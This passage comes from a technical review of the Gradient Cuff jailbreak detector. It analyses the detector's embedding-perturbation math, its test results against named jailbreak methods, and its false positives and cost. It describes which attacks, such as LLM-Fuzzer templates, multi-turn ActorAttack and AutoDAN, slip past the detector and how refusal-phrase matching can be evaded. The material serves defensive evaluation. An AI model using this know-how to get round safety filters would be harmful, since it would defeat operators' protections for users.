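Whether 1.28 is a small step depends on the length of the embedding vectors. The closest published measurements for LLaMA-2 come from LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. *Efficient Multi-modal Large Language Models via Progressive Consistency Distillation* (2025) lists LLaVA-1.5's language model as Vicuna-7B, and the version of Vicuna that Hu and colleagues tested is a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B.

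*The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports an average length of 1.08 for LLaVA-1.5's text embeddings. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 0.83 and a maximum of about 1.22 for the text embeddings in a set of 5,000 image–text pairs. Gradient Cuff's probe is longer than all three of these lengths.

Training on images may have changed LLaVA's embeddings, but probably not by enough to matter here. In Li and colleagues' figures, the average is 0.80 for Qwen2.5 and 0.86 for its image-reading version.

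The next table calculates the probe length at μ = 0.02 for several models, using the published averages:

| Model | Embedding dimension | Average embedding length | Probe length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (Qi and colleagues) | 4,096 | 0.83 | 1.28 | 1.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (Li and colleagues) | 4,096 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
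| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.93 |

In all of these models, the probe is about as long as a typical embedding or longer.

A shift of this size greatly changes what the model's first layer receives. Models of this kind rescale each token's vector to a standard length before each layer uses it. If a probe of length 1.28 is added at right angles to an embedding of length 0.83, the result has length 1.53, and its cosine similarity to the original (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is only 0.54. Adding the same probe to two such embeddings that were at right angles to each other raises their similarity to 0.70, so each shifted embedding is closer to the other than to its own original embedding.

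The prompt may still keep its meaning. The probe shifts every token by the same vector, so the differences between tokens don't change, and the shift is typically only 0.02 along any one direction that matters to the model.

The landscape plots give some evidence that meaning survives. At about this distance, the refusal loss stayed close to 1 for ordinary prompts but dropped for GCG jailbreaks. If the shift had erased the content of both, the model should have responded to both the same way. The flat surface for ordinary prompts is weaker evidence by itself, because a gibberish response would also count as a non-refusal, since it contains no refusal phrases.

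An operator could set the probe's length relative to the embeddings instead of fixing μ. *Noiser* (2025) does something similar when it adds noise to embeddings to find which input tokens matter. It divides the noise by its expected length so that the noise has the same size in models with different embedding dimensions.

A step that is small compared with the embeddings would require many more answers per point. The average embedding has a length of 0.83, and probes one tenth as long would require a μ of 0.0013. To keep the noise in each slope at its present level, the detector would then need about 2,400 answers per point instead of ten.

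### What Gaussian smoothing measures

Gradient Cuff's estimate has an exact meaning at any radius, although it isn't the slope at the prompt. Define the smoothed refusal loss as the average of φ over all Gaussian probes:

φ_μ(x) = the average of φ(x + μu) over random u

The gradient of the smoothed function φ_μ is the average of φ(x + μu) × u / μ. Subtracting φ(x) first, as Gradient Cuff does with its estimate f(x), leaves the average unchanged because u averages to zero. Berahas and colleagues point out that the subtraction keeps the variance from growing without bound as μ shrinks. Gradient Cuff's vector therefore equals the gradient of φ_μ on average, and its bias is the difference between that gradient and the gradient of φ.

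Smoothing would help at temperature 0, because φ would jump between 0 and 1 and have no useful gradient anywhere, while φ_μ would still change gradually near the jump.

In 4,096 dimensions, however, almost none of the probes being averaged are close to the prompt. About 99% of them land between 1.24 and 1.32 away from it. If a jailbreak sits on a narrow peak, with φ equal to 1 at the prompt and 0 everywhere at those distances, then φ_μ and its gradient are both about 0 at the prompt.

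### The steepest possible slope

A smoothed function that stays between 0 and 1 can't be arbitrarily steep. The limit takes three steps to derive:

1. Along a direction v of length 1, the slope of φ_μ is the average of φ(x + μu) × z / μ, where z is the component of u along v. This z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Since φ lies between 0 and 1, the average is largest if φ is 1 whenever z is positive and 0 whenever z is negative.
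3. The average is then 1 / (μ√(2π)), which for μ = 0.02 is 19.9.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove a sharper result, in which the limit depends on the value of the smoothed function. If φ_μ(x) = q, and a standard normal variable falls below z_q with probability q, the slope is at most

exp(−z_q² / 2) / (μ√(2π))

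They also give a simpler limit that is twice as large at q = 0.5. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) uses the simpler limit for text classifiers.

The table applies the sharper limit to Gradient Cuff. The last column converts each slope to points on the detector's scale, which stretches a gradient's length by a factor of about 20:

| Smoothed refusal loss at the prompt | Steepest possible slope | Typical score from that slope alone |
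|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.9 | 404 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 15.9 | 322 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 8.8 | 178 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 5.2 | 104 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1.3 | 27 |

The slope of φ_μ alone typically can't reach LLaMA-2's threshold of 429. At least 12% of the squared score at that threshold must come from something else, such as a change in the refusal rate that is the same in every direction, a sharp bend in φ, or noise. The slope can reach Vicuna's threshold of 131, but only if between about 7% and 93% of the answers to perturbed copies are refusals.

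The reported scores go up to 1,013, which is more than a million when squared. The gradient of φ_μ has length at most 19.9, so its squared length is at most 398. More than 99.9% of that largest squared score therefore comes from random variation in the estimate, which would average away if the detector used enough directions.

Salman and colleagues tried to attack image classifiers with a gradient estimate that needed only function values and was correct on average. The attack was quite weak even with many noise samples, and they suspected that the estimate's variance was too high. Their formula lacked the subtraction that Gradient Cuff uses, so its variance was probably higher than Gradient Cuff's.

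### The score ceiling

The spread is easiest to see when every direction flips the outcome completely. Suppose the model never refuses a jailbreak but always refuses its perturbed copies, so every D is −1. The estimate is then

g(x) = −(1 / (Pμ)) × the sum of the P random vectors

The refusal loss now affects the result only through the sign. The length of this vector is the maximum score, √(d / P) / μ, which depends only on the settings and is about 1,012 here.

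The repeated score of 1,013.24 among GCG jailbreaks on LLaMA-2 is almost exactly this maximum. It is also the 75th percentile for prompts from a modified version of GCG. On Vicuna, the 75th percentile for ordinary GCG is 1,003.08, which is about what a prompt would score if all but one of the 100 answers to its perturbed copies flipped to refusals.

More directions would lower the ceiling, to about 320 with 100 directions and 101 with 1,000, because the random vectors cancel more completely. With enough directions, a benign prompt with a modest slope would outrank a jailbreak whose refusals return in every direction.

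A second run at half the radius (μ = 0.01) could show how many high scores come from such flips. A prompt on a steady slope should keep its score, while one whose answers still flip in every direction should score about 2,024.

### Restored and lost refusals

The score's lack of a sign is a bigger problem with long probes, because a strong enough disturbance can garble the answers. A garbled answer usually contains no refusal phrase, so the detector counts it as compliance.

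Two prompts can pass stage one and both score about 506 for different reasons. The model never refuses the first prompt but refuses in half its answers to each perturbed copy, so D is −0.5 in every direction. It refuses the second prompt in five of ten answers, and the perturbed copies produce only gibberish, so D is +0.5. The detector blocks both prompts on either model. The designers intended the first result, but the second shows only that the probe broke the prompt.

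Stage one limits the damage. A prompt that passes it has at most five refusals in ten answers, so lost refusals can raise the score to 506 at most. The effect gets smaller when the model refuses the original less often:

| Refusals in ten answers to the original | Score if all refusals disappear | Blocked on LLaMA-2 | Blocked on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 506 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 405 | No | Yes |
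| 3 | 304 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 202 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 101 | No | No |

For a prompt that passes stage one, a score well above 506 must come mostly from restored refusals. Hu and colleagues report only the lengths for GCG, not the signs of the changes, and don't say whether they excluded prompts that stage one would block. For a prompt that the model always refuses, garbled answers would produce the same 1,013.24. The landscape plot for Vicuna suggests restored refusals, because the loss is highest at the unaltered jailbreak.

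Keeping the sign would take no extra queries. The detector could average the ten D values and block only prompts with a strongly negative average. The average is −0.5 for the first prompt above and +0.5 for the second. This method would also detect the flips that cancel out of an accurate gradient, but it would miss a steady slope, because increases in some directions would offset decreases in others.

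### What randomized smoothing certifies

Gradient Cuff samples Gaussian noise around an input, as randomized smoothing does, but it doesn't inherit that method's guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derive the distance that the method can certify. If there are two labels and the winning one has probability q among the noisy copies of an image, they prove that no change to the image shorter than

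R = μ × z_q

can alter the result. Here μ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z_q is defined as before. If 84% of noisy copies get the winning label, R equals μ. If 97.7% do, R is 2μ.

The proof uses the worst-case classifier that fits the observed probability, which has a straight boundary perpendicular to the change. Even for this classifier, the winning label keeps a majority until the change reaches R. The theorem holds for any classifier, even one that gives random answers, so it could apply to a language model.

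Cohen and colleagues certified that 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard image collection, would be classified correctly despite any change with length below 0.5. Salman and colleagues raised this to 56% by training on images designed to fool the smoothed classifier.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to Gradient Cuff because the detector compares noisy copies with the unperturbed prompt instead of taking a majority vote over the copies. The refusal rate at the unperturbed prompt, f(x), isn't smoothed, so a tiny edit to the prompt could change it sharply and therefore change every D.

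An operator could build a detector that takes such a vote and blocks a prompt if most of its noisy copies are refused, but the certified distance would be tiny. Suppose the detector samples one answer from each of 100 copies at μ = 0.02, and all 100 are refusals. At the 99.9% confidence level that Cohen and colleagues use, q is at least 0.933 and R is 0.03. They calculate that even a radius of 4μ, here 0.08, takes about 100,000 samples in the best case.

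With Gradient Cuff's shared probes, the certificate would also apply only to changes that move every token by the same vector, whereas replacing a word moves one token and leaves the rest where they were. Separate noise for each token would fix this, but replacing an embedding of length 0.83 with another of the same length at right angles to it moves the token 1.17. Certifying that distance from 100 unanimous answers would require a μ of 0.78, which would move each token about 50, or 60 times the length of its embedding. With 100,000 answers, the noise would still move each token about 19, which would probably make any prompt unreadable to the model.

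Cohen and colleagues also trained their classifiers on noisy images, because those are the inputs the classifiers have to label. The models that Hu and colleagues tested had no comparable training on shifted embeddings. A certificate would guarantee only that the verdict stays the same nearby, so a jailbreak that the detector misses could also have a certificate.

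## How well does gradient probing detect jailbreaks in tests?

In the tests that Hu and colleagues published in 2024, Gradient Cuff and the model's own refusals together stopped 88% of jailbreaks on LLaMA-2 and 74% on Vicuna. They also stopped 2% to 3% of ordinary prompts. In other researchers' later tests on newer models, the detector did anything from blocking half of all coding questions to blocking nothing.

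### The original tests

Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and turned them into jailbreaks by six methods:

- GCG appends an optimized string of characters to the request.
- AutoDAN evolves a readable prompt by repeatedly recombining the most successful versions.
- PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies.
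- Base64 encodes the request as a string of letters and digits.
- LRL, short for "low-resource language", translates the request. The languages here were German, French, Swedish and Chinese, so the results may not carry over to languages with much less training text.

The researchers set the false positive target at 5%, ran each test with five random seeds and averaged the results:

| Prompts | Refused on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Refused on Vicuna-7B |
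|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| AutoDAN | 84.2% | 49.2% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 69.4% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Base64 | 80.2% | 100% |
| LRL | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Average of the six attacks | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Benign prompts | 2.2% | 3.4% |

The weakest result is for AutoDAN on Vicuna, and it depends heavily on the threshold. In a separate comparison, Hu and colleagues lowered the false positive target for Vicuna from 5% to 3.4%. The measured false positive rate fell only from 3.4% to 2.6%, but the share of AutoDAN prompts refused halved to 24.0%. Many AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna must therefore score only slightly above the usual threshold of 131, a range that sampling noise alone can reach.

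The false positive rates are uncertain because they are based on only 100 benign prompts. If a detector blocks two of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true false positive rate runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. A detector with a true rate of 5% would block two or fewer about 12% of the time. Running five seeds doesn't narrow the interval much, because each run uses the same prompts.

Hu and colleagues describe their margins of error as standard errors from the five runs. But the margins match the formula √(q(1 − q) / 100) for a share q of 100 prompts, which gives the published 0.015 for the 2.2% on LLaMA-2, so they reflect the number of prompts, not the variation between seeds. The margin for the six-attack average, 1.3 points on LLaMA-2, matches the same formula with 600 independent prompts, but all six attacks start from the same 100 requests, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

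### What the gradient stage adds

Hu and colleagues also ran the detector without its gradient stage, and with a stricter false positive target of 1%:

| Version | Jailbreaks refused, LLaMA-2 | Benign refused, LLaMA-2 | Jailbreaks refused, Vicuna | Benign refused, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one only | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Both stages, 1% target | 79.7% | 1.2% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
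| Both stages, 5% target | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

With the 1% target, the gradient stage adds 10 points on LLaMA-2 and 24 on Vicuna, with almost no measured increase in false positives. With the 5% target, it adds 18.5 and 44.7 points, respectively.

These rates include the model's own refusals, and Vicuna refused 23.3% of the jailbreaks with no detector. Stage one raised this to only 29.6%, so nearly all of the detector's benefit on Vicuna came from stage two. Stage two also uses 100 of the 110 queries. Without the zero-perturbation control described earlier, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the gradient rather than extra sampling.

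A smaller test covered two models from other families. Gradient Cuff raised the refusal rate for Base64 prompts from 1% to 66% on Gemma-7B and from 3% to 100% on Qwen2-7B. Hu and colleagues also tried GCG prompts they optimized against Vicuna. Gemma already refused 89% of these and Qwen2 refused 76%, and the detector raised the rates to 91% and 97%. These gains are hard to judge because the researchers give no false positive rates for either model.

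### Blocked prompts and prevented harm

Blocking a jailbreak attempt that would have failed adds to the true positive rate but prevents no harm, because the model would have refused or given a useless answer.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful, then did the same with Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. GPT-4 classified only 16.2% of the unprotected LLaMA-2's answers to jailbreaks as harmful, so most of the jailbreaks failed on that model even without a detector. Gradient Cuff cut the rate to 2.8%, a reduction of 83%. On Vicuna, it cut the rate from 46.4% to 13.0%, a reduction of 72%. The percentage reductions were almost the same when Llama Guard 2 judged the answers.

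The gap between blocking prompts and preventing jailbreaks was much wider in a test by other researchers. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared Gradient Cuff with other guardrails on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B, using nine attacks. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. On Llama-3, Gradient Cuff blocked an average of 73% of the jailbreak prompts across the nine attacks, but it reduced the attacks' average success rate by only 38%, from 23.7% to 14.8%.

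The GCG results explain the difference. Without a detector, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 13 of the 100 GCG prompts. Gradient Cuff blocked 86 of the prompts, but 8 of the 14 it let through got harmful answers, so the number of harmful answers fell by only 5. Roughly, it caught more than 90% of the failed jailbreaks and fewer than half of the working ones. The numbers are small and the answers vary from run to run, but *SelfGrader* reports nearly the same result from four runs, with 14.25% of GCG prompts passing and the success rate falling from 13% to 7.25%.

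A detector that measures refusals predictably misses jailbreaks that keep working after a perturbation, because they get no refusals and so score zero. Failed jailbreaks get many refusals, so stage one can block them without any gradient.

Gradient Cuff did much better against GCG on Vicuna-13B, cutting the success rate from 89% to 9% in Wang and colleagues' test and to 6% in the *SelfGrader* test. The detector can evidently catch working jailbreaks when small perturbations make the model refuse again, as the landscape plots for Vicuna-7B suggested. It failed against LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates written by people. On Vicuna-13B, every LLM-Fuzzer prompt passed the detector, and the success rate was 78%, compared with 82% without the detector.

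Gradient Cuff lowered the average success rate across all nine attacks on Vicuna-13B from 64.9% to 41.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results on this model to its poor safety training. Gradient Cuff relies on the target model's own behavior, so it has little to measure when the model seldom refuses harmful requests.

### Where the independent tests agree

*SelfGrader* follows Wang and colleagues' setup closely and uses all nine of their attacks. Three of them generate new prompts for each test, which makes their pass rates hard to compare. The other six are GCG, AutoDAN, jailbreaks that people had posted online, harmful requests in Bengali from the MultiJail dataset, DrAttack and ActorAttack. DrAttack splits a request into harmless-looking pieces, and ActorAttack spreads it over several turns of a conversation. The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts that passed Gradient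 Cuff, so lower is better:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, *SelfGrader* | Vicuna-13B, Wang and colleagues | Vicuna-13B, *SelfGrader* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted online | 5.8% | 7.1% | 35.1% | Ran out of memory |
| GCG | 14.0% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 2.5% | 48.0% | 78.0% |
| DrAttack | 13.0% | 5.8% | 83.0% | 13.0% |
| Bengali | 14.9% | 16.1% | 0% | 1.9% |
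| ActorAttack | 64.8% | 0.3% | 80.5% | 59.0% |

The two studies' results agree for GCG and Bengali prompts on both models. In both studies, AutoDAN is far harder to detect on Vicuna than on Llama-3. Hu and colleagues also found it far harder to detect on Vicuna than on LLaMA-2.

Sources disagree about which kinds of attack Gradient Cuff can handle. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* divides jailbreaks into "competing objectives" attacks, which set a model's instruction following against its safety training, and "mismatched generalization" attacks, which use forms that safety training barely covered, such as Base64. Its comparison table lists Gradient Cuff as defending against only the first type. But in Hu and colleagues' tests, Base64 prompts on Vicuna had the highest refusal rate of all, and few Bengali prompts got past the detector on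 either model in the table above.

The target model seems to matter more than the type of attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, 88% of the same Bengali prompts passed, as did 52% of DrAttack prompts and 98% of ActorAttack prompts. The average pass rate over the six attacks was 50%, compared with 8% on Llama-3 in the same study.

### The disagreement over ActorAttack

On Llama-3, 64.8% of ActorAttack prompts passed Gradient Cuff in one study and 0.33% in the other. Both studies used 600 prompts from the same dataset, and in both, about 22.7% of the prompts got harmful answers when the model had no detector. Chance can't explain the gap, because the *SelfGrader* result varied by only about 0.4 percentage points over four runs.

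A stricter threshold in the *SelfGrader* test could explain the difference, though neither study lists a threshold for Gradient Cuff in its experimental settings. The false positive rates seem to support this explanation, since the detector blocked 8.3% of the 805 everyday instructions in AlpacaEval in Wang and colleagues' test and 24.1% in the *SelfGrader* test. But a stricter threshold should have lowered the pass rates for every attack, and the rates for four of the other five attacks in the table were slightly higher in the *SelfGrader* test.

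False positives on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, don't fit a stricter threshold either. Gradient Cuff blocked 10.0% of these prompts in the *SelfGrader* test. Wang and colleagues published a rescaled score for the same benchmark, where 0 is the highest false positive rate (22.1%) and 1 is the lowest. Gradient Cuff scored 0.55. If the lowest rate was close to zero, that is a false positive rate of about 10%, the same as in *SelfGrader*.

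The results for Prompt Guard, a different detector, suggest a better explanation. Prompt Guard is a small classifier that takes only the prompt as input, so its verdict shouldn't depend on which model it protects. In *SelfGrader*, its results were identical for all four target models on the Bengali prompts and the ones posted online. But on ActorAttack, it let through 0% of prompts for Llama-3, 41% for Vicuna-13B, 98% for Qwen3.5-9B and 100% for Qwen2.5-7B. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it let through 99.5% for both models.

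*SelfGrader* therefore probably used different ActorAttack inputs in different runs, perhaps by combining the turns of each conversation differently. If so, the 0.33% is not good evidence that gradient probing detects such attacks. The 64.8% figure is more plausible because the pass rates for the other models were also high.

The 64.8% may not all be detector mistakes, because ActorAttack asks questions that look innocent by themselves, and most of those prompts got no harmful answer. With Gradient Cuff, the attack's success rate on Llama-3 was 11.8%, about half the rate without a detector.

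X-Teaming, in which several agents plan a conversation together and revise it as they go, was harder to stop. In Wang and colleagues' test on Llama-3, Gradient Cuff lowered its success rate from 91% to 64%, while every other guardrail left it at 85% or higher. In the *SelfGrader* test, Gradient Cuff lowered the rate to 1%. But Prompt Guard let through every X-Teaming prompt in Wang and colleagues' test and none in the *SelfGrader* test, so the prompts probably differed here too.

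### False positives on other kinds of prompts

Hu and colleagues measured false positives on prompts from the same source as their calibration set. The *SelfGrader* researchers used four collections of harmless prompts, and the share that Gradient Cuff blocked varied widely:

| Benign prompts | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math problems) | 15.3% | 18.0% | 0% |
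| HumanEval (coding tasks) | 51.2% | 0% | 0% |
| AlpacaEval (everyday instructions) | 24.1% | 13.9% | 0% |
| OR-Bench (harmless but alarming) | 10.0% | 12.4% | 3.5% |

On Llama-3, the detector blocked coding tasks five times as often as prompts chosen because they look dangerous. Coding exercises are clearly safe, so ambiguity about safety can't be the cause. *SelfGrader* attributes the blocks to an unstable filtering process but gives no details. The perturbation may garble the code in the prompt, so that the model apologizes for not understanding it. The phrase search would then count each apology as a refusal, which would raise the score. Recording the answers to the perturbed copies would show whether this happens.

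The threshold may also have been too low for Llama-3, since a detector calibrated to block 5% of everyday prompts shouldn't block 24% of AlpacaEval prompts. Running the released code without recalibrating its default threshold of 100 would produce many false positives.

Harmless prompts with alarming words raise the false positive rate even when the threshold is calibrated. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* calls these "pseudo-malicious" prompts and gives the example "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" As described earlier, a detector set to block 5% of ordinary prompts blocked 12% of pseudo-malicious ones. An operator whose users often ask about crime, medicine or computer security should therefore include such questions in the calibration set.

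### When jailbreaks are rare

Most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it. The next table applies the published rates to a hypothetical million prompts, of which one in 1,000 is a jailbreak. For the two tests on Llama-3, the AlpacaEval figures stand in for rates on ordinary prompts.

| Source of the rates | Jailbreaks stopped, of 1,000 | Ordinary prompts stopped, of 999,000 | Share of stopped prompts that are jailbreaks |
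|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, Hu and colleagues | 883 | 21,978 | 3.9% |
| Vicuna-7B, Hu and colleagues | 743 | 33,966 | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues | 731 | 82,917 | 0.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, *SelfGrader* | 923 | 240,659 | 0.4% |

At the Vicuna rates, the service would block about 46 ordinary prompts for every jailbreak it blocked. If one prompt in 100 were a jailbreak, 18% of the blocked prompts would be jailbreaks.

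If one in 1,000 prompts is a jailbreak, the false positive rate on Vicuna would have to be about 0.07%, with no loss of detection, for half of the stopped prompts to be jailbreaks. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a researcher would have to test about 4,000 benign prompts and get no false positives, so a test set of 100 is far too small. Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that detection would suffer, because even their 1% target for false positives lowered the refusal rate for jailbreaks on Vicuna from 74% to 54%.

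These numbers matter most if the service refuses every prompt the detector flags. An operator could instead run a more careful check on flagged prompts. The detector would then only have to narrow a million prompts down to about 35,000, but the 257 jailbreaks it missed would never reach the second check.

### Do set phrases still identify refusals?

Gradient Cuff recognizes a refusal by searching for a short list of English phrases. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no such list can be complete, and their results show that it can be a poor measure of harm. On unprotected Vicuna, 76.7% of answers to jailbreaks contained none of the phrases and so counted as successful attacks, but GPT-4 judged only 46.4% of all the answers harmful. By GPT-4's judgment, therefore, about four in ten of the counted successes were harmless.

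The detector can tolerate some of these errors because it needs only a difference in refusal rates between a prompt and its perturbed copies. It can't work if the search misses nearly all of a model's refusals, which may have happened on Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model. *SelfGrader* reports that Gradient Cuff blocked none of the 2,215 jailbreak prompts or 2,119 benign prompts given to this model.

Without a detector, the model gave harmful answers to only about three of the 2,215 jailbreaks. If it was refusing the rest, stage one should have blocked most of them. The model may have answered harmlessly without refusing, or the phrase search may have missed its refusals. In both cases f would be 1 at every point, so every D would be 0 and every prompt would score zero, which is consistent with the reported result. A software fault could also be responsible. *SelfGrader* does not explain the result.

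The search can fail on newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may use up the 128 tokens that the released code allows before it gets to the refusal, so the search misses it. With a higher limit, the search may find "I cannot" in the reasoning and count a refusal even when the model goes on to comply.

Other models give a partial answer. If asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home, a model might explain the danger but leave out the recipe. This response is safe but may not contain any of the listed phrases. As in Larsen's study, the measured consistency of refusals would depend on whether partial help counts as a refusal. Gradient Cuff's scores would also depend on this choice.

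An exact search also misses refusals worded slightly differently from the phrases on its list. "I won't help with that" contains none of the phrases, and neither does "I’m sorry, but I can’t help" if the model outputs curly apostrophes and the list has straight ones. A refusal in Bengali wouldn't match either, which could be one reason why 88% of Bengali prompts passed on Qwen2.5-7B even though only 5.4% of them got harmful answers without a detector.

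An operator could replace the phrase search with a language model that judges each answer. The method for estimating the gradient wouldn't have to change, since it needs only a yes-or-no verdict. However, the judge would have to read up to 110 answers per prompt, and its inconsistency would add noise to the score. Partial answers would also remain ambiguous if the judge looked for refusals. If it could reliably recognize harmful answers instead, the operator could have it check only the answer the user is about to receive and wouldn't need the gradient.

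## What does a check cost, and what do other detectors achieve for less?

For most prompts, Gradient Cuff has the protected model write 110 answers before the user sees one. Its designers measured a delay of about 5 seconds, and another group measured 40. Several other detectors take less than a second because they don't generate full answers.

### From queries to seconds

Hu and colleagues timed the detector on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat by running it ten times on a single prompt, using one A800 graphics processor (GPU). They reduced the delay by generating many answers at once (batching).

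| Work | Answers | Time | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1 | 0.42 s | 0.42 s |
| Stage one | 10 | 0.97 s | 0.097 s |
| Both stages | 110 | about 4.7 s (11.2 times 0.42 s) | 0.043 s |

Batching saves time because a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory to produce each token. For a single answer, this takes longer than the arithmetic. In a batch, the GPU uses each reading to produce a token for every answer, so ten answers take only 2.3 times as long as one. But each answer still needs its own arithmetic, which takes up more of the time as the batch grows. Going from 10 answers to 110 made the run nearly five times as long.

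The figure of 11.2 therefore describes the delay for one user with a GPU to themselves. A busy service already fills its batches with answers to different users. In the 4.7 seconds that one check takes, the same GPU could have written about 110 answers for other people. If all answers are equally long, such a service needs about 111 times as much computing capacity with the detector as without it. (The ten answers at each point start from the same prompt, so the model has to read only 11 versions of the prompt, which saves a little.)

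The answers generated for a check can be shorter than the user's answer, which reduces the detector's relative overhead. The released code limits each one to 128 tokens, so a check generates at most 14,080 tokens, up to 28 times the length of a 500-token answer to the user.

### Why ordinary prompts cost the most

Gradient Cuff stops early only for prompts that stage one blocks. Every other prompt, including nearly every ordinary one, goes through both stages.

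With stage one alone, the system refused only about 1% of benign prompts, so about 99% of them would need all 110 queries. Jailbreaks can need fewer, but even if stage one accounted for every refusal in that test, the average jailbreak would still take about 40 queries on LLaMA-2 and 80 on Vicuna.

Ordinary prompts also tend to get longer test answers, since a refusal may end after a sentence while a poem or a program runs to the length limit. Most chat services display an answer as the model writes it, so users normally wait only for the first words. But with Gradient Cuff, they see nothing until the check is over.

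### Why independent timings differ

*SelfGrader* reports that Gradient Cuff added 39.76 seconds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where an answer without a guardrail took 0.86 seconds. That is 46 times the normal running time, compared with 11.2 times in the original test.

Part of the difference comes from hardware. The *SelfGrader* test used RTX A6000 cards, which read memory at 0.77 terabytes per second, while an A800 reads at about 2 terabytes per second.

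Answer length probably also affects how long a check takes. At two bytes per weight, an A800 needs about 6.6 milliseconds per token to read a 7-billion-parameter model, so an answer that took 0.42 seconds can't have been longer than about 60 tokens. The prompt that Hu and colleagues timed must therefore have had a short answer, and one with 128-token answers would have taken at least twice as long.

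Batch size could explain most of the rest. If the *SelfGrader* test generated 128-token answers in 11 batches of ten, one batch for each point, the GPU would have read Llama-3-8B's weights once per token in each batch. An A6000 takes about 21 milliseconds per read, so the reads would take 29 seconds in total. Arithmetic and software overhead could plausibly account for the remaining 10 seconds.

Gradient Cuff added 16 GB of memory use on Vicuna-7B in the original test but only 1.8 GB in *SelfGrader*. Smaller batches could explain the difference, because the model stores intermediate results for every answer in progress. But so could the choice of model, since Llama-3-8B stores only a quarter as much per token as LLaMA-2-7B at the same numerical precision.

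Wang and colleagues used faster H800 GPUs to measure how much delay guardrails add on benign prompts. On harmless prompts that look harmful, Gradient Cuff was the third slowest of 13 guardrail versions, after the two versions of GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Most of the other guardrails added half a second or less.

*SelfGrader* reports the reverse order. GuardReasoner took 12 to 13 seconds, and Gradient Cuff took three times as long. A slower GPU alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, since it would slow down both. Some of the *SelfGrader* timings look too high. Prompt Guard, a classifier with only 86 million parameters, took 10.28 seconds in *SelfGrader* but added almost no delay in Wang and colleagues' test. Gradient Cuff's 40 seconds may therefore include overhead that a well-run service would avoid. Even so, Gradient Cuff is among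 the slowest detectors in both studies.

### What else 110 queries can buy

SmoothLLM is the natural comparison to Gradient Cuff because it also samples answers to many perturbed copies of a prompt, though it perturbs the text instead of the embeddings. Hu and colleagues ran it with 110 copies of each prompt, with 20% of the characters swapped for random ones. On Vicuna-7B, SmoothLLM took 4.24 seconds and Gradient Cuff took 4.59, with nearly equal memory use.

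At this budget, Gradient Cuff stopped 1.16 times as many jailbreaks as SmoothLLM on LLaMA-2 and 1.80 times as many on Vicuna. The table adds other detectors from the same study, including some that are much cheaper:

| Detector | Model answers per check | Jailbreaks refused, LLaMA-2 | Benign refused, LLaMA-2 | Jailbreaks refused, Vicuna | Benign refused, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff, 5% target | up to 110 | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |
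| Gradient Cuff, 1% target | up to 110 | 79.7% | 1.2% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 110 | 76.3% | 0.4% | 41.3% | 0% |
| Erase-Check | up to 110 short verdicts | 86.5% | 98.8% | 90.5% | 86.2% |
| Perplexity filter | none | 73.2% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | one short verdict | 76.0% | 4.0% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

The ratios of 1.16 and 1.80 compare detectors with different false positive rates. With its stricter target, Gradient Cuff refuses benign prompts almost as rarely as SmoothLLM does, and the ratios fall to 1.04 on LLaMA-2 and 1.30 on Vicuna.

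SmoothLLM's low false positive rate is misleading, however. It rarely refuses an ordinary question, but the model answers a garbled version of the prompt, which often spoils the answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, LLaMA-2 scored 27.1% with SmoothLLM and 37.8% with Gradient Cuff. Vicuna scored 30.3% and 46.2%, respectively.

Later results for SmoothLLM are also poor. In Wang and colleagues' test on Llama-3, SmoothLLM with 10% of characters swapped raised the average success rate of jailbreaks from 23.7% without any guardrail to 30.3%. The whole increase came from ActorAttack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%.

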